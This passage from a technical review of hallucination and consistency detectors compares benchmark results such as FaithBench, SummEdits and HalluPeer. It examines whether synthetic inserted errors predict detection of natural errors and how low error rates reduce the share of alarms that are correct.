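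| Self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 |

False answers to questions helped the detector find errors in summaries, but the improvement stopped after two rounds. The small detector matched GPT-4o on average but remained four points behind on summaries. One round of self-play also improved two detectors that give no reasoning and had already been trained on RAGTruth's human labels, raising their scores on summaries from 69.9% to 72.5% and from 66.1% to 68.8%.

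Yang and colleagues' process depends on human labels to start the detector and on human-written answers to check the generator, although they describe it as free of external supervision. They do show that it doesn't depend on larger models, since no stronger model writes the errors, labels or explanations.

### Small detectors and prompted general models

Si and colleagues report an average of 86.4% for FaithLens and 86.1% for GPT-5.2 over 12 tasks, including HoVer. The self-play paper repeats these figures next to its own 84.4%, which covers only the 11 tasks from LLM-AggreFact. Leaving out HoVer makes the averages comparable:

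| Model | Parameters | 11 tasks, macro-F1 (%) | Summaries, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.8 | 84.1 |
| Hallucination Self-Play, round 2 | 4 billion | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | Not public | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, prompted | 685 billion | 84.8 | 84.6 |
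| GPT-4o, prompted | Not public | 76.3 | 71.4 |

The scores of FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are too close to rank the two with only about 90 claims per task. On summaries, FaithLens matches DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that wrote its explanations.

The gap between FaithLens and the older small detectors is also uncertain. Si and colleagues say they used the cleaned benchmark, but their scores for older models are close to those Seo and colleagues measured before cleaning. In Seo and colleagues' tests on the LLM-AggreFact tasks, cleaning raised MiniCheck's score from 81.6% to 86.7% and GPT-4o's from 76.8% to 85.0%. If Si and colleagues tested the older models on the original labels and FaithLens on the corrected ones, much of its lead would disappear when all the models were tested on the same labels.

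Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on these tasks from 85.4% to 90.9%. They took the examples from ANLI and their own synthetic data, so synthetic errors can also help a general model without further training.

Scores for newer systems mostly come from other tests or measures. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which presents a detector for several kinds of AI failure, reports a ROC-AUC of about 0.76 on one part of LLM-AggreFact, but ROC-AUC is not comparable with macro-F1. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests newer general models on a different benchmark. In one of its English tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 71.3% accurate, so the choice of general model can matter more than the choice between FaithLens and GPT-5.2.

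The small detectors' clearest advantage is their low running cost. Si and colleagues estimate that checking about 1,200 claims costs $0.10 with FaithLens, $1.20 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

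## Do synthetic errors predict performance on natural ones? Tests from 2020 to 2026

Researchers also test detectors by inserting synthetic errors into good summaries. Goyal and Durrett found on XSum that a detector can score high on synthetic errors but near chance on natural ones. A test made of inserted errors is therefore useful only if its scores help predict how well detectors find natural errors.

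### Counting inserted errors: GO FIGURE

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted up to three errors into each of 500 reference summaries from XSum, and did the same for CNN/DailyMail and the chat collection SAMSum. They swapped names and pronouns, negated verbs and replaced adjectives with their opposites. A good measure of consistency should give lower scores to summaries with more errors, so its correlation with the number of errors should be close to −1. The team also labelled the natural errors in 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries generated by the language model T5.

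| Measure | Inserted name and pronoun errors, XSum | Other inserted errors, XSum | Natural errors, XSum | Natural errors, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| SummaQA (F1) | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

ROUGE-1 did badly on inserted errors, giving higher scores to summaries with more negated verbs and reversed adjectives, and it was no use on natural errors either. But doing well on inserted errors was little evidence that a measure would work on natural ones. FEQA, which writes questions about the summary and checks whether the document gives the same answers, had a perfect correlation with the number of inserted errors and almost none with natural errors.

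The contrast between inserted and natural errors looks larger than it is. Each correlation for inserted errors comes from three averages, one for each number of errors, and averaging over 500 summaries removes most of the noise. BERTScore's correlation was −1.00 even though its average fell only from 83.53 to 83.21. The correlations for natural errors compare individual summaries, and their labels are unreliable, since three annotators reached an alpha of only 0.32 on a sample. The test can show that a measure reacts to certain changes on average, but not that it can pick out a bad summary.

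None of the ten measures in the study was trained on corrupted summaries, so the results are about testing with inserted errors and don't show whether training on them is useful.

### Small edits checked by people: SummEdits

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, had a language model write the changes and people decide which of them were errors. Their method has three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and its summary, and rejects the summary if it has any flaw.
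2. GPT-3.5 Turbo makes many small edits to the summary, each producing a new version.
3. The same annotator labels each version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers discard the borderline ones.

One summary describes a technique that "boosts" the performance of image generators when training data is "limited and diverse". Changing "boosts" to "improves" keeps the summary consistent, but changing "limited" to "abundant" makes it false. Annotators already know the document and judge only a small change, so they work quickly and label reliably. Agreement between them was 0.92, and each example cost a twentieth of the usual amount. The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries in ten fields, including news, legislation, sales calls and Shakespeare's plays. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people.

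In SummEdits, the same model edited both the consistent and the inconsistent summaries, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising edited text. This makes the dataset a good test of whether a detector can pick up small differences in meaning. It is a weaker test for errors that arise when a summariser fuses two events or drops the name that a pronoun refers to, because the edits change a few words of a summary that was already correct. It also leaves out borderline cases, which a detector would have to classify in practice.

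The editing method also affects how hard the errors are to detect. On *SummExecEdit* (2024), another benchmark of model-written edits, the best detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% accuracy. A low score on such a benchmark may mean that the detector is weak or that the edits are unusually subtle.

### Old and new summarisers: AggreFact

The problem with natural errors is that they go out of date. For AggreFact, Tang and colleagues combined nine human-labelled datasets and split the summaries by the age of the summariser. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail summaries. QAFactEval and QuestEval, like FEQA, use question answering. SummaC-ZS is the version of SummaC that keeps only the highest score for each summary sentence.

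| Detector | Older systems (%) | Early transformers (%) | BART, PEGASUS and T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| Average of all nine detectors | 72.6 | 66.9 | 59.8 |

The average fell by almost 13 points from the oldest summarisers to the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to older systems making obvious errors, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. The average did not fall on XSum, where, without DAE, it was 58.3% for the oldest systems and 60.1% for the newest.

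Older systems wrote 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so they dominate any overall score. Weighted by the number of summaries, QAFactEval averages 75.6%, almost 11 points above QuestEval's 64.8%, but on the newest summaries it is two points behind. Someone choosing a detector by its overall score could therefore pick one whose advantage is in finding errors that summarisers no longer make.

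The ranking on the newest summaries is uncertain. These scores use a separate threshold for each dataset. When Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for the newest group, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0% and QuestEval rose to 70.2%, with margins of error of three to four points.

### The same detectors on inserted and natural errors

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the SummEdits paper, tested 13 detectors on synthetic and natural errors. The synthetic test used 150 hand-picked examples from FactCC's synthetic data, 25 of them correct, and the natural test used the newest summaries in AggreFact. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the detectors.

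| Detector | Inserted errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8 | 71.6 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.3 | 70.2 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| DAE | 67.2 | 76.0 |

DAE ranked near the bottom of the 13 detectors on inserted errors, catching only 12% of the changed dates, but it ranked first on natural errors. SummaC was nearly perfect on inserted errors and scored 25 points lower on natural ones. One version of SummaC was trained on FactCC's synthetic examples, which may explain its near-perfect score.

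Across all 13 detectors, the two sets of scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.53, or 0.77 without DAE. Inserted errors can separate strong detectors from weak ones fairly well, but they don't predict how high a detector will score on natural errors or which detector will be best.

Some of the drop on natural errors comes from incorrect labels. GPT-4 flagged errors in 101 AggreFact summaries that were labeled consistent in the dataset. An annotator read its explanations and judged that 80 of them identified a real error, at least in part. Reading the explanations first may have made the annotator more likely to agree, but GPT-4 seems to have been right about most of these summaries.

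The choice between inserted and natural errors can also change which detector seems worth using. GPT-4 and QAFactEval are nearly tied on AggreFact, but GPT-4 leads by almost 17 points on SummEdits. The inserted errors may not be the only reason for that gap, since SummEdits covers many kinds of text besides news.

### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

All the summarisers in AggreFact predate ChatGPT. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled 660 summaries by ten newer language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. To avoid spending experts' time on obvious cases, they ran five detectors on a large collection of summaries and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries.

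The annotators also separated harmful errors from harmless ones. They labelled an addition "benign" if the passage did not support it but a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was an error at all. A summary counts as bad if it has an unwanted or questionable error. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
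|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 40.8 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo and the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck have similar balanced accuracies but tend to make opposite errors. About two thirds of the summaries are bad, and from this share and the two scores one can estimate how each detector handled good and bad summaries. By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo passed about 95% of the good summaries but caught only about a fifth of the bad ones. MiniCheck caught roughly two thirds of the bad ones but also flagged more than half of the good ones.

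The selection explains much of why the scores are so low. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose five detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will split three to two on about 26% of summaries. The majority is right in 20.5% of all cases and wrong in 5.1%, so the accuracy of each detector on the split cases is

(0.205 × 3/5 + 0.051 × 2/5) / 0.256 = 0.56

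A detector that is right 80% of the time on ordinary summaries would then score 56% on these. Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The effect applies most directly to the five detectors used to select the summaries, which include GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and TrueTeacher. MiniCheck was not among them but did no better, so the summaries seem to be hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for summaries in general.

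Later scores are much higher. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a new prompting method called FaithJudge raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy to 79.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 84.0%. The dataset's growth to 75 passages by then can hardly explain GPT-4o's 23-point gain, so the low scores of 2024 reflected the prompts as well as the difficulty of the summaries.

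Results on FaithBench do not clearly show whether training on synthetic examples helps. MiniCheck, trained partly on synthetic examples, scored about the same as TrueTeacher, which was trained on real summaries. Small detectors did much better on LLM-AggreFact, whose texts, unlike FaithBench's, were not selected because detectors disagreed about them.

### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic test sets

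In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) reviewed tests for unsupported or false statements by language models and sorted the tests by the origin of the errors.

| Origin | How the errors arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes them while doing its normal task | FRANK |
| Semi-natural | A model makes them under conditions chosen to provoke errors | PsiloQA, which withholds the text needed to answer a question |
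| Synthetic | Researchers or a model create them on purpose | HaluEval, which has a model write false answers |

By these definitions, FaithBench is closer to semi-natural than to natural. Its summarisers made their own errors, but some of its passages, such as those that mix facts about two people in the same profession, were designed to cause errors.

Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic data may not transfer to natural errors, because the synthetic data may contain traces of how researchers made it. Semi-natural tests overstate the failures that their conditions provoke. Natural tests are closest to real use, but their error rates vary with the model and the task. The paper compares ways of scoring detectors that mark the exact words of an error, but it does not measure the gap between synthetic and natural scores.

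### A successful transfer: HalluPeer

The most favourable recent result comes from peer reviews of scientific papers, where the error is a false statement about the paper under review. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences from real reviews to contain one of 205 types of error. A second check removed rewrites that kept the original meaning. They trained detectors on reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, with these errors inserted.

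To test transfer to natural errors, two experts checked 1,161 real reviews from another conference, NeurIPS 2024, against the papers reviewed, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors in 20. The trained version of Qwen3-32B flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews without errors, a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

| Detector | Bad reviews found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Real errors among alarms (%) |
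|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0 |

Training on inserted errors helped both Qwen models detect natural ones. They found more of the bad reviews and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold alone could not have done both. Qwen3-32B found all 20 bad reviews after training, but it found 19 without it, so little of the perfect detection rate is due to training. With only 20 bad reviews, the true detection rate could be as low as 83%.

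The errors may have been unusually easy to imitate. In the real examples that Lin and colleagues print, one reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used the model Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimises a value it actually maximises. Both look like the output of a swap rule. However, these examples come from a separate search in which people checked reviews chosen by the detector, so they may have missed other types of error. The reviewers were also human, and a summariser may make different mistakes.

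### Why rare errors matter

The trained detector flagged 272 reviews, but only 20 of them, about one in 14, had a real error. The separate search found 11 confirmed errors among 200 flagged cases, a similar rate. In some of the false alarms, the reviewer had accurately quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper.

The share of real alarms depends on how common errors are. If a share π of the texts are bad, and the detector flags a share *R* of the bad texts and a share *F* of the good ones, then

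share of real alarms = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The next table applies the detection and false alarm rates from the real reviews to collections with different shares of bad reviews.

| Bad reviews (%) | Real alarms, trained Qwen3-32B (%) | Real alarms, Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.9 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 97.3 |
| 1.7, as in the real reviews | 7.4 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 61.9 |

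Balanced accuracy, the usual measure, is the same in every row, at 89.0% for Qwen3-32B and 92.4% for Claude. This three-point gap corresponds to a twelvefold difference in how often an alarm is right. Claude's figures are imprecise because they are based on three false alarms, but its advantage is far too large to be due to chance. The trained Qwen3-32B would have to cut its false alarm rate from 22.1% to 1.8% for half of its alarms to be right.

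The rarity of real errors also explains most of the difference between the synthetic and real results. A Qwen3-32B trained on data from the same conference was tested on a synthetic set in which about half of the reviews had an inserted error. There, 87% of its alarms were correct, and its false alarm rate was about 13%. Even if that rate had stayed the same on the real reviews, only about 12% of its alarms would have been correct.

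Most tests of detectors for bad summaries contain far more errors than a good summariser would make. In SummEdits, 63% of the summaries are inconsistent. On FactCC's own test sentences, 46% of its warnings are correct. If only 2% of the sentences were wrong, and its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 11%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. Someone who checked only the flagged reviews by hand would read 272 instead of 1,161 and miss none of the known errors, so the detector could save work even though most of its alarms are false. A program that deleted or rewrote every flagged review would damage more than 12 good ones for each bad one it caught.
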